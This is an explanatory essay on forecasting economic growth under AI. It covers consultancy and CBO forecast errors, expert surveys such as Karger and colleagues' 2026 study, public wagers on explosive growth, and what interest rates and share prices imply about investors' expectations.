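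World output has grown roughly 3 percent a year since 2016, the rate in PwC's baseline without new AI. US growth has also been close to Accenture's baseline. Nobody can observe what growth would have been without AI, and PwC warned that wars, trade disputes and financial crises could hide its effect. But for PwC's forecast to be right, a pandemic and a war would have had to cancel almost exactly the gain it predicted. Both forecasts for 2030 will miss by a wide margin unless world growth accelerates about as much as in the most extreme AI scenarios. PwC predicted a gain of "up to" a certain size, so a smaller gain wouldn't strictly contradict it.

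Accenture's forecast has nine years left, and its growth rate is for an economy that has fully absorbed AI. Goldman Sachs said later in 2023 that it expected a measurable effect on US GDP to begin in 2027, so its forecast can barely be tested yet.

Large companies have taken up AI sooner than McKinsey forecast, but the economic gains have come more slowly. McKinsey expected about 70 percent of companies to use at least one kind of AI by 2030. Baily and colleagues report that the share in McKinsey's own survey had reached 88 percent by November 2025, but that sample leans toward large corporations. The Census Bureau's representative survey found only 17 percent of US firms using AI in March 2026. In "The state of AI in 2026", published in August, McKinsey found that 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before.

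PwC has since estimated a possible boost of about the same size by 2035, five years later than in its earlier estimate, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Adoption May Boost Global GDP by 15 Percentage Points by 2035*.

All four firms sell services connected with their forecasts. Accenture, McKinsey and PwC advise companies on adopting AI, and PwC wrote that it was using its findings to get clients "ready for the age of AI". Goldman Sachs raises money for technology companies. This doesn't make the numbers wrong. The academics Aghion and Bunel estimated 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year from their historical comparison, close to PwC's and McKinsey's figures. But a firm selling advice on AI has little reason to publish an estimate as low as Acemoglu's, so consultancies' published forecasts probably lean high as a group.

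## Official projections and the measured size of forecast errors

Government agencies keep all their growth forecasts on file, so researchers can calculate how large the errors usually are and whether the forecasts tend to be too high or too low. Consultancies, by contrast, choose when to publish a forecast and don't have to revisit it.

### Two American projections for 1960

Two American studies, from 1948 and 1956, projected population and output for 1960 to estimate demand for farm products. Johnson later compared both with what happened. The 1948 study underestimated population by 22 million, or 12 percent, and total output by about 20 percent, which implies that it underestimated output per person by about 9 percent. Its data ended in 1947, so over 13 years it underestimated annual growth by roughly 1.7 percentage points for total output and 0.7 for output per person.

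The population error, which came mostly from the baby boom, accounts for more than half of the error in the total output forecast. The study also underestimated the labour force, though by a smaller margin. Births can't explain that error because everyone working in 1960 was already alive in 1947.

The 1956 study was very accurate on population, the labour force, and total and per-person output. Its task was easier because it forecast about seven years ahead instead of thirteen, and the baby boom was already visible in the data. It was less accurate on individual products, with substantial errors for beef, eggs, milk and cotton. Two forecasts are too few to show whether the method had improved.

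### The Congressional Budget Office's record

CBO, the nonpartisan agency that prepares budget projections for Congress, has published an economic forecast every winter since 1976. It uses a form of growth accounting to estimate the economy's potential output from the potential labour force, the services of the capital stock and TFP, and it uses a separate model for fluctuations around that path (CBO 2025).

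CBO (2023) scored these forecasts against the outcomes, along with those of the White House and the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts. If $e_i$ is the error of forecast $i$ (forecast minus outcome) and there are $n$ forecasts, the two most useful measures are

$$\text{average error}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i \qquad\qquad \text{root mean square error}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2}$$

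The average error shows whether a forecaster tends to predict too high or too low, since misses in opposite directions cancel. The root mean square error shows how large a typical miss is and gives extra weight to large ones.

| Five-year forecasts of real growth, 1979–2018 (points a year) | CBO | White House | Blue Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Average size of error, ignoring direction | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
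| Root mean square error | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

CBO's forecasts have been only slightly too high on average. This bias accounts for about 3 percent of its total squared error (the square of the average error divided by the square of the root mean square error), compared with about 17 percent for the White House. The rest is variation around the average error. CBO attributes its errors to turning points in the business cycle, changes in productivity trends, data revisions and the pandemic, among other things. The three forecasters also tended to make their large overestimates at the same times, so averaging their forecasts would not have reduced the errors much.

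CBO's five-year growth forecasts were slightly more accurate than its two-year forecasts, which had a root mean square error of 1.3 percentage points. A recession sharply lowers average growth over two years, but over five years the recovery makes up for some of the loss.

Whether official forecasts were too optimistic or too pessimistic on average depends on the years examined. Cashell (2006), in *Long-Term Economic Growth and Budget Projections*, found that forecasts by the same three sources from 1985 onward were all too pessimistic on average. The White House had the smallest average error because it was the most optimistic. The computer boom dominated those years. In the 2023 study, which also covers the early 1980s and the slow growth after 2007, the White House has the largest average error.

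A no-change forecast would have had a typical error about as large as CBO's. If the forecast for each of nine five-year periods from 1980 to 2024 had been the average growth rate from 1948 to the start of that period, the root mean square error would have been about 1.2 percentage points, by a rough calculation from today's GDP data. These forecasts would have been too high by about 0.9 points on average, a much larger bias than CBO's, because the workforce grew more slowly than in the postwar decades. CBO can see such changes coming in population data, and its detailed method seems to have removed most of the bias without reducing the typical error.

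By 2014, CBO had cut its 2007 projection of potential output by 7.4 percent, an error of nearly 0.8 percentage points a year over ten years. In 2018 it erred in the other direction, projecting growth of 2.0 percent a year through 2024. The economy grew 2.5 percent a year despite the pandemic, as libertylensecon points out in *Hubris in Scorekeeping*.

### Ten years ahead, in 38 countries

Longer-range forecasts for many countries have a worse record. In an article published by the IMF, Ayhan Kose, Franziska Ohnsorge and Naotaka Sugawara studied surveys of professional forecasters from 1998 to 2018, covering 38 economies that produce about 90 percent of world output. Forecasts of growth six to ten years ahead were too high by 1.2 percentage points on average, and forecasts for three years ahead were too high by 0.7. Forecasts of world growth made a decade earlier exceeded actual growth in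 every year from 2008 to 2018 except 2010.

Forecasters raised their long-range forecast for world growth from 3.0 to 3.4 percent between 1998 and 2007, during the boom before the financial crisis, then cut it to 2.5 percent by 2018. Their forecasts followed recent growth up and then down, as American productivity forecasts did in the same years.

The average error of 1.2 points is six times CBO's. Part of the difference arises because many of the 38 countries are poorer ones whose fast growth faded. The test also covers only eleven outcome years, almost all after the worst financial crisis since the 1930s, so 1.2 points probably overstates the usual bias. The direction of the bias is better supported than its size, because other studies have also found that growth forecasts tend to be too optimistic, and more so at longer horizons.

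Climate researchers need growth projections too, because richer economies use more energy. They often split carbon dioxide emissions into four factors:

$$\text{CO}_2=\text{population}\times\frac{\text{GDP}}{\text{population}}\times\frac{\text{energy}}{\text{GDP}}\times\frac{\text{CO}_2}{\text{energy}}$$

Burgess and colleagues (2020), in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*, compared each factor behind emissions in scenarios from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, with data for 2005 to 2017. The scenarios assume no new climate policy. Emissions grew more slowly than in the scenarios, mainly because GDP per person did. They think income per person is unlikely to catch up with the scenarios before mid-century.

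This is further evidence of optimism, but it is not independent, because the period from 2005 to 2017 includes the same crisis. Scenario builders also say that they are not forecasting, but users often treat their baselines as forecasts. A study of climate damage that assumes too rich a world will misestimate both emissions and the size of the economy at risk.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose a country's growth over a decade has a lasting part and a temporary part, which includes luck, commodity prices and recovery from a crisis. A country that has just grown very fast probably had a good temporary part, and it can't count on having another. The best guess for the next decade then lies between its recent growth and the average for all countries:

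$$\text{expected growth}=m+\rho\,(g-m)$$

Here $m$ is the average, $g$ is the country's recent growth and $\rho$ is the share of the difference between them that lasts. With an average of 2 percent, recent growth of 8 percent and $\rho$ of 0.3, the forecast is 3.8 percent. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, argued that regression to the mean is the most conspicuous feature of growth rates across countries, and that growth in one decade is a weak guide to growth in the next. Episodes of growth above 6 percent per person typically lasted about nine years, then growth usually fell to about 2 percent, often abruptly. They warned that China and India might therefore grow much more slowly than forecasters expected, though they did not call a sharp slowdown inevitable.

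China has since slowed, but gradually. Its official GDP growth averaged a little under 6 percent a year from 2015 to 2024, compared with about 10 percent in the three decades before 2010. Professional forecasters had allowed for some slowing. According to the IMF article, their long-range forecast for China rose only from 7.5 percent in 1998 to 7.7 percent in 2008, after a decade of growth near 10 percent. The 1998 forecast turned out too low and the 2008 forecast about right.

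The idea helps with countries that are catching up, and it would have improved the old forecasts of when the Soviet Union or Japan would overtake America. It applies less clearly to a frontier economy, which has no group of similar countries whose average can supply $m$. The economy's own history can supply it instead, but growth in American income per person has stayed so close to its long-run rate that there is seldom much to correct.

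Productivity growth varies more, so the formula can at least be tried on it. With $\rho$ at 0.3 and the averages since 1947, it would have predicted about 2.8 percent in 1973, 1.9 percent in 1995 and 2.5 percent in 2004. Actual growth in the periods that followed was 1.4, 3.1 and 1.4 percent. The formula did not predict the slowdown after 1973, and at the other two dates it got the direction of the change right but greatly underestimated its size. Growth rose above its earlier average after 1995 and fell below it after 2004.

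Even where the formula works, it depends on the mean staying constant. If AI raised the long-run growth rate, pulling every forecast back toward 2 percent would be the wrong correction.

### How wide an honest range is

Treating each year's growth as an independent draw around a fixed average gives a narrow range. Yearly US growth since the war has had a standard deviation of roughly 2.5 points. Averaged over 50 years, the uncertainty would be

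$$\frac{2.5}{\sqrt{50}}\approx 0.35 \text{ points}$$

and a 90 percent range around 2 percent would run only from about 1.4 to 2.6. But nobody knows the true average exactly, and it may drift. Statistical models that allow for drift produce much wider ranges.

In *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) estimated the uncertainty by asking a panel of experts for probabilities and by fitting a statistical model to the slow movements in past growth. Their main result for growth in world GDP per person from 2010 to 2100 was a median of 2.1 percent a year with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, a wider spread than existing forecasts implied.

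The table shows what that distribution implies for income after 50 years for someone who starts at $20,000, roughly the world average after adjusting for prices. The figures are approximate because they are based on a bell-shaped (normal) distribution and apply the 90-year spread to 50 years.

| Position in the distribution | Growth (% a year) | Income after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.3 | $23,000 |
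| 16th percentile | 1.0 | $33,000 |
| Median | 2.1 | $57,000 |
| 84th percentile | 3.2 | $97,000 |
| 95th percentile | 3.9 | $135,000 |

The top figure is almost six times the bottom one. A pension fund or climate model that uses only the median leaves out most of the information from the experts and the data.

Müller, Stock and Watson (2022), in *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*, estimated income paths for 113 countries together, using data from 1900 to 2017. In simplified form, the logarithm of income per person in country $i$ is

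$$y_{i,t}=f_t+c_{i,t}$$

where $f_t$ is a trend that all countries share and $c_{i,t}$ is the country's distance from it. Some countries close that distance within decades, and others so slowly that a century of data can't show whether they are converging at all. Estimating the countries together lets one with a short or erratic record borrow information from the others, and this narrows the ranges compared with a separate estimate for each. Over a hundred years they remain very wide.

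### What these distributions make of 5, 10 or 15 percent

Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus's figures imply a probability of about 0.4 percent that growth will average 5 percent a year for 90 years, if the distribution is normal. Those figures cover the whole world for the rest of the century, while most AI forecasts concern a frontier economy over about a decade. Müller and Watson's earlier range for US productivity, which gives a 90 percent chance of growth between 0.6 and 3.4 percent a year over ten years, is closer to that case.

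Distributions with the same 90 percent range can assign very different probabilities to extreme outcomes. The table uses two distributions fitted to the range: a normal distribution and a Student's $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom. Extreme outcomes are far more likely under the $t$ distribution.

| Average growth over ten years | Normal distribution | Fat-tailed distribution |
|---|---|---|
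| 5% or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 10% or more | Less than 1 in $10^{20}$ | 1 in 8,000 |
| 15% or more | Less than 1 in $10^{50}$ | 1 in 50,000 |

No frontier economy has averaged anywhere near 10 percent growth over a decade, so the data can't show which column is better. The numbers for 10 and 15 percent depend almost entirely on the choice of formula.

They also assume that growth keeps coming from the same process. Someone who allows a probability $p$ that AI changes the process within the decade, and a probability $q$ of 10 percent growth if it does, should calculate

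$$P(\text{growth}\ge 10\%)\approx p\,q+(1-p)\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tiny number from the table. If $p$ is 2 percent and $q$ is one half, the answer is 1 percent, and $\varepsilon$ makes no practical difference to it. Data since 1900 supply $\varepsilon$ and say almost nothing about $p$.

Older history gives a very rough value for $p$. Frontier growth has clearly shifted to a new regime once in the past 500 years, in the nineteenth century, which implies a rate of about 2 percent per decade. A single event can't support a precise rate. That shift also took generations to reach full speed, so growth of 10 percent within a decade of such a shift would be rarer still. A much higher estimate of $p$ has to rely on evidence about AI itself.

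The twentieth-century data still have some bearing on the question because they cover electrification, the car, antibiotics and the computer, along with two world wars and a depression. None of these pushed growth outside a fairly narrow band for long, so a forecast of 15 percent growth implies that AI will affect growth far more than any of them did. The record also makes 5 percent growth for a decade improbable, but that would be a much smaller departure from experience, since US productivity grew by about 3 percent a year through most of two long booms.

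### The Budget Office's adjustment for AI

CBO added an AI effect to its baseline in February 2026, for the first time according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The adjustment raises annual productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points from 2026 to 2036, according to AEI, another think tank. CBO projects that output in 2036 will be 1 percent higher than it would be without AI, according to Bove (2026), *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*. CBO's figure is close to Acemoglu's and below most bank forecasts.

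AI's effect is too small to show in CBO's headline growth projections. *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (CBO, 2026) projects that potential GDP will grow 2.1 percent a year to 2030 and 1.8 percent a year after that. CBO's summary of the outlook (2026) lists wider use of generative AI as one of several offsetting factors, with slow growth of the labour supply working in the opposite direction.

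The adjustment is also far smaller than CBO's usual errors. The agency's 2023 review used a root mean square error of 1.2 points to estimate a two-thirds chance that growth would fall between 0.6 and 3.1 percent, compared with its five-year forecast of 1.9 percent. The 0.1-point adjustment is a twelfth of that error, so it will be impossible to tell from GDP in 2036 whether CBO was right to make it. The adjustment does affect the budget, since by CBO's rule of thumb an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth lowers deficits by roughly $300 billion over ten years.

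CSIS considers the adjustment premature. Its economist Philip Luck argues that the recent rise in US productivity came mostly from firms shedding workers they had kept on through the pandemic, and he warns that a mistake could add $2.2 trillion to federal borrowing. At $300 billion for each tenth of a point, that corresponds to an error of about 0.7 points of yearly growth, much larger than the AI adjustment. Growth would fall by that much if the whole labour-driven part of the recent acceleration reversed. CBO forecasts that output per worker will grow 1.4 percent a year, according to American Action Forum's *Productivity and Politics*, while output per hour has grown at a 2.4 percent rate since 2022. The two measures differ, but CBO doesn't appear to have assumed that the recent pace will continue.

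*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), supports Luck's narrower point. It found that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far. CBO has therefore included the gain in its forecast before anyone has found it in the data. In the 1990s, CBO waited for proof and its forecasts fell years behind the boom. An adjustment of 0.1 points is a low-risk way to avoid repeating that delay.

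Douglas Elmendorf, who ran CBO from 2009 to 2015, told The Center Square that he would include a bigger boost from AI than CBO did, but added that "I don't think anybody can know" the true size. CBO finished its economic forecast in early December 2025, so its adjustment does not reflect AI advances in 2026.

The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) projects real GDP growth of 3.0 percent a year over eleven years. Econbrowser's *What Drives the Administration’s Trend GDP Forecast?* (2026) quotes the underlying assumption that productivity will grow 2.9 percent a year. The White House attributes that growth to deregulation, tax cuts and AI, and cites 1948 to 1963 as a precedent. The GDP projection was above every forecast in the Wall Street Journal's April survey of economists.

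*Misunderstanding CBO*, by former CBO director Holtz-Eakin, compares each ten-year average of US productivity growth with the average for the following ten years. The average rose by at least 1.2 percentage points, the increase needed for 3 percent GDP growth, in only six comparisons (2.7 percent), none of them in this century. Because the ten-year windows overlap almost completely, the six are probably neighbouring quarters around the start of the computer boom, which would make them a single event in about 75 years of data.

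CBO's error record implies a higher chance of reaching the White House forecast. That forecast of 3.0 percent is 1.2 points above CBO's 1.8, exactly one root mean square error, and growth should exceed a forecast by at least that much about one time in six. But some of CBO's past underestimates came from faster workforce growth, and the White House assumes almost none, so the real chance is probably between the two figures. The White House's own five-year forecasts have been 0.5 points too high on average, and according to CRFB's *Trump CEA Projections Tracker*, GDP has so far fallen well short of the current administration's earlier projections.

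Outside the United States, official forecasters have mostly left AI out of their projections. A Peterson Institute commentary, distributed by Targeted News Service in December 2026, found that fiscal authorities in 13 of 16 advanced economies expect slower productivity growth than they did in 2019.

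## Expert surveys, wagers and market prices

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth can also come from asking people what they expect or from looking at how they bet and invest.

### What five groups expected in early 2026

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues ran the most detailed survey so far, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The questions took about eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

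Respondents first forecast the US economy as they expected it to develop. They then forecast it under three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030, and said how likely each scenario was. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a skilled person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all software jobs that take five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counted only if the AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

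The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly GDP growth. "AI experts" combines the company employees and the policy researchers.

| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29 if AI progress is rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

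Government agencies and private forecasters typically project growth of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run, so 2.5 percent is fairly optimistic by their standards. It is also very close to the 2.4 percent the economy averaged from 2021 to 2025. The economists' answers are consistent with one another, since weighting their medians for the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios (2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 percent) by the scenarios' probabilities gives 2.5 percent.

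Economists therefore expect AI that outperforms people at most tasks to add less than one percentage point to growth before 2030. Their most common explanation was that firms took decades to make full use of electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Growth of about 4 percent would match the postwar boom of 1951 to 1973, but growth per person would be higher because the population grew faster then.

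Only about 3 percent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues invited (147 of 4,866) finished the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, but reweighting their answers by experience and region barely changed the results. The survey website displayed past growth prominently, which may have pulled answers toward past rates.

The survey's answers about AI quickly became outdated. AI agents already finish many day-long software tasks, so the slow scenario for 2030 has more or less arrived in software. This may matter little for the growth forecasts. In February 2026, a separate expert panel gave the rapid scenario higher odds than this survey did but made nearly the same economic forecasts.

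The University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center asked prominent economists a vaguer question, whether AI will bring "a substantial increase" in the growth of income per person in the United States and Western Europe over ten years. The question didn't put a number on "substantial", so nobody can score the answers. According to Karger and colleagues, most economists in the center's polling agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much. Daron Acemoglu wrote that the applications needed for large effects don't exist yet. Darrell Duffie of Stanford agreed with the statement despite his uncertainty, and Chad Syverson expected substantial gains that official figures would at first understate.

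### Forecasts from the AI industry

People who build AI expect far more. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei's forecast of 10 to 15 percent growth a year and a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30 percent a year "and beyond" in the coming decade. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which would mean growth of 100 percent in a year.

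Cunningham's list of forecasts shows the same division. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek forecast 2.8 extra percentage points a year in 2023, one of the highest figures from economists on the list. According to Asterisk, almost all the economists on the list forecast less than 3 points, and the insiders forecast much more.

Industry forecasts deserve some discount because the forecasters often work for or own shares in companies that benefit from high expectations. Moll and Imas suggest a more innocent reason, that insiders extrapolate from their own surroundings to the whole economy. Amodei and Aschenbrenner also said only what growth *could* be, which a person can honestly say whether they give 15 percent growth a one in ten chance or consider it nearly certain.

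### Do the two camps disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham argues that the disagreement is mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about how the economy will respond. If he is right, economists told to assume very capable AI should forecast very fast growth, but in the 2026 survey they forecast 3.3 percent.

Karger and colleagues tested the claim more formally by splitting up the variance in economists' growth forecasts. If $Y$ is growth and $s$ the AI scenario, then

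$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid s)]+\mathrm{Var}(E[Y\mid s])$$

The first term is the spread of growth within each scenario, and the second is the spread caused by not knowing which scenario will occur. Each term combines the uncertainty of individual forecasters with the differences between forecasters.

| Source of variance in economists' forecasts for 2030 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
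| Differences between forecasters about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
| Differences between forecasters about which scenario will occur | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the economics is about fifty times as large as disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may have understood "rapid" differently, which would make some disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics.

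A bigger limitation is that this calculation compares economists with one another, while Cunningham's claim compares economists with AI insiders. Economists expect growth to differ by only about one percentage point between scenarios, so their disagreement about which will occur barely affects their growth forecasts. The likelihood of rapid AI progress would matter a great deal to the forecast of someone who expected it to bring growth of 12.5 percent, the middle of Amodei's range. The next table combines each view of the economics with each view of AI, and assumes growth of 2.3 percent if progress isn't rapid, as the economists' answers imply.

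| | 14% chance of rapid progress | Rapid progress certain |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 3.3% if progress is rapid | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Growth of 12.5% if progress is rapid | 3.8% | 12.5% |

Convincing an economist that rapid AI progress is certain adds 0.8 points to their growth forecast, and convincing them only about the effects of that progress adds 1.3. The forecast reaches Amodei's number only if the economist is convinced of both. Cunningham could still reply that insiders expect AI to advance well beyond the survey's rapid scenario, and the survey can't settle that.

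*The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate between the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, comes closer to isolating the economic question because both assumed AI that could do most or all human tasks. Besiroglu gave a 65 percent chance of explosive growth, which they defined as at least ten times the past century's rate for a decade or more. Clancy gave 10 to 20 percent. He pointed out that growth had stayed steady through a century of automation. Besiroglu replied that earlier machines each automated a small piece of production and required expensive changes around them, while AI could take over many tasks at once.

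Asterisk describes a 2022 tournament in which debate slightly widened the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. The 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the probability that world output would grow more than 15 percent in at least one year before 2100. After they read each other's arguments, the median superforecaster's estimate fell from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, while the median AI expert's stayed at 25 percent.

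### Wagers on explosive growth

In August 2026 Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen win if US real GDP per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its highest quarterly level from a year or more earlier.

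The peak rule excludes recoveries from recessions, such as the one in the spring of 2021, when US output was about 12 percent higher than a year earlier but only slightly above its pre-pandemic level. The population figure counts only humans, even if statisticians someday include AI systems. If no quarter qualifies, Moll and Ho win in early 2034, when the government publishes its first estimate for the last quarter of 2033.

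The wager consists of three separate bets at the same odds. Moll has $40,000 against MacAskill's $10,000, and Ho has $100,000 against $25,000 from each of the other two. The amounts rise with inflation, and nobody has put money in escrow. If $p$ is the probability of a qualifying quarter, the two sides break even when

$$240{,}000\,p=60{,}000\,(1-p)$$

which gives $p=0.2$. The fast-growth side should therefore believe the chance is above 20 percent, and Moll and Ho should believe it is below. The odds don't reveal how far above or below, and five people who agreed terms on social media are not a market.

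EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has since joined MacAskill's side and the economist Robin Hanson has joined Moll's. It puts Moll's stake at $80,000 against $20,000, which would be consistent with Patel adding $10,000 at the same odds.

The 2026 survey suggests that most experts would consider 20 percent too high, though the questions differ. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist gave a 10 percent chance that growth would average above 5.5 percent from 2025 to 2029. But if growth were 15 percent in one year and 2 percent in the other four, it would average 4.5 percent, so a qualifying year could occur without the average exceeding 5.5 percent.

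Earlier wagers concern the whole world. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett bet Ted Sanders that real world output would exceed its previous yearly peak by 30 percent in some year before 2043. Barnett also wins if world energy use does the same. Sanders staked $4,000 against Barnett's $1,000, which again implies a 20 percent probability. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes taking a similar bet against Barnett, on output alone, with $2,000 against his $500. Caplan thinks regulation will be the hardest obstacle to such growth, since getting building permits can take a decade.

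These two bets pay in shares of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, bought at 2023 prices. Caplan reasoned that $2,000 in cash would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett turned out to be right. Paying in shares also changes the odds. If the shares were worth three times as much in a world of explosive growth as in an ordinary one, Barnett would stand to win twelve times what he stands to lose, and he would break even if explosive growth had a probability of about 8 percent instead of 20.

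In another wager, with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Caplan has bet against dramatic change in either direction by the end of 2044. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky expects AI to transform the world economy but doesn't know whether the result will be good or terrible.

A wager provides little evidence about a forecasting method, even once the bet is settled. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would become cheaper over the next decade, and Simon won. Later calculations showed that Ehrlich would have won in most ten-year periods since 1900.

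### What interest rates should do before a boom

Investors bet far more money on the future than survey respondents or people who make public wagers. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise sharply if investors expect AI to transform the economy.

Their argument rests on consumption smoothing, people's preference for a steady standard of living over a feast after a famine. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If many people reason this way, lenders become scarce and interest rates rise. In the simplest version,

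$$r=\rho+\frac{g}{\sigma}$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate, $g$ the growth of consumption per person, and $\rho$ a measure of impatience. The elasticity $\sigma$ is high for people who readily shift their spending between years. With $\rho$ at 1 percent and $\sigma$ at 1, growth of 1 percent gives a real rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

Expecting a catastrophe would also raise real interest rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. High real rates could therefore reflect expectations of either explosive growth or extinction, while low rates would be evidence against both expectations.

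US ten-year real rates were 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 and a little below 2 percent in late 2025, when thirty-year rates were around 2.5 percent. The late-2025 rates predate the AI advances of 2026, but they were far below what confident expectations of a boom would produce. Using the past relationship between real rates and growth, Chow and colleagues calculated that the 2022 rate implied average US growth of 2.6 percent over the next ten years, though they warned against taking the number seriously.

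Low rates are much weaker evidence against a *possible* boom. The formula above assumes that everyone knows how fast growth will be. When growth is uncertain, the price of a bond depends on how much people will value its payout in each possible future, and money is worth most in the futures where people are poorest. If $C_0$ is consumption now and $C_{10}$ consumption in ten years, then with $\sigma$ at 1 the price today of one dollar in ten years, adjusted for inflation, is

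$$P=e^{-10\rho}\,E\!\left[\frac{C_0}{C_{10}}\right]$$

The table applies this to investors who expect growth of either 15 percent a year for ten years or 2 percent a year.

| Probability of 15% growth | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 7.5% |
| 100% | 16.2% |

A 20 percent chance of explosive growth adds only 1.6 points to the ten-year real interest rate, and could add no more than about 2.2 points however large the boom. Rates also move that much for other reasons. US ten-year real rates rose by nearly 3 points between the end of 2021 and late 2025, mostly because the Federal Reserve raised its rates to fight inflation. We can therefore infer from current rates that investors don't regard explosive growth as likely, but not whether they give it a 5 percent chance or none.

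### Objections to the interest-rate argument

Economists disagree widely about the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. Chow and colleagues say it is usually set between 0.2 and 2. Over that range, 30 percent growth implies a real interest rate anywhere from 16 to 151 percent. Even the lowest of these rates would be extraordinary, so the disagreement matters less for a boom that is large and certain than for one that is modest or uncertain.

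Two other objections concern whether people would feel less need to save. If AI creates new products that people badly want, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, they will still value extra money when they are rich. And if people care mostly about how they compare with their neighbours, a boom that makes everyone richer won't reduce their desire for more. In the extreme version of either case, expected growth would not affect real rates at all.

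Households may also fail to see the boom coming. Chow and colleagues reply that interest rates would still move if financial investors foresaw it. Their argument depends on those investors being good at judging a technology with no precedent, which critics doubt.

Their data weakly support the argument's direction. They used inflation-linked bonds and surveys of expected growth in several countries, and found that real rates were about 0.6 percentage points higher when expected growth was one point higher. Expected growth explained at most 27 percent of the variation in rates, and only 1 percent in a larger sample of countries where they had to estimate real rates from ordinary bonds. In four rich countries, higher real rates also tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years.

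That pattern mostly does not hold within the United States. At the end of 1999, the ten-year real rate was about 4.3 percent, and the economy grew about 1.8 percent a year over the next decade. At the end of 2012, the rate was about −0.7 percent, and growth over the next decade was about 2.3 percent a year. Inflation-linked bonds were new and hard to trade in 1999, which probably raised their rates somewhat, but not enough to explain the difference.

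### Share prices in 1999

Pete Klenow, a Stanford economist, answered the Clark Center's question about AI and growth with "The stock market seems to think so." Share prices are harder to read than he suggests. The price of a share that pays a dividend $D$ is roughly

$$P=\frac{D}{r-g}$$

where $r$ is the return that investors require and $g$ the growth of dividends. Faster growth raises $g$, but it also raises $r$ through consumption smoothing. Set $\rho$ at 3 percent and let growth double from 2 to 4 percent. If $\sigma$ is 2, the price goes from 50 to 100 times the dividend. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, it falls from 20 to about 14 times.

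Chow and colleagues add that AI companies might not keep their profits, because governments could nationalise the companies, and that some leading laboratories are privately held. Hopes for growth would raise share prices, but fear of a catastrophe would lower them.

Investors paid too much for shares the last time they were this excited about a general-purpose technology. At the end of 1999, S&P 500 shares paid dividends of about 1.2 percent of their price. For investors to earn the 7 percent real return that American shares had averaged historically, dividends had to grow by 5.8 percent a year above inflation forever. Companies also returned money through share buybacks, which made the required growth somewhat lower, but it was still far above any rate the economy had sustained.

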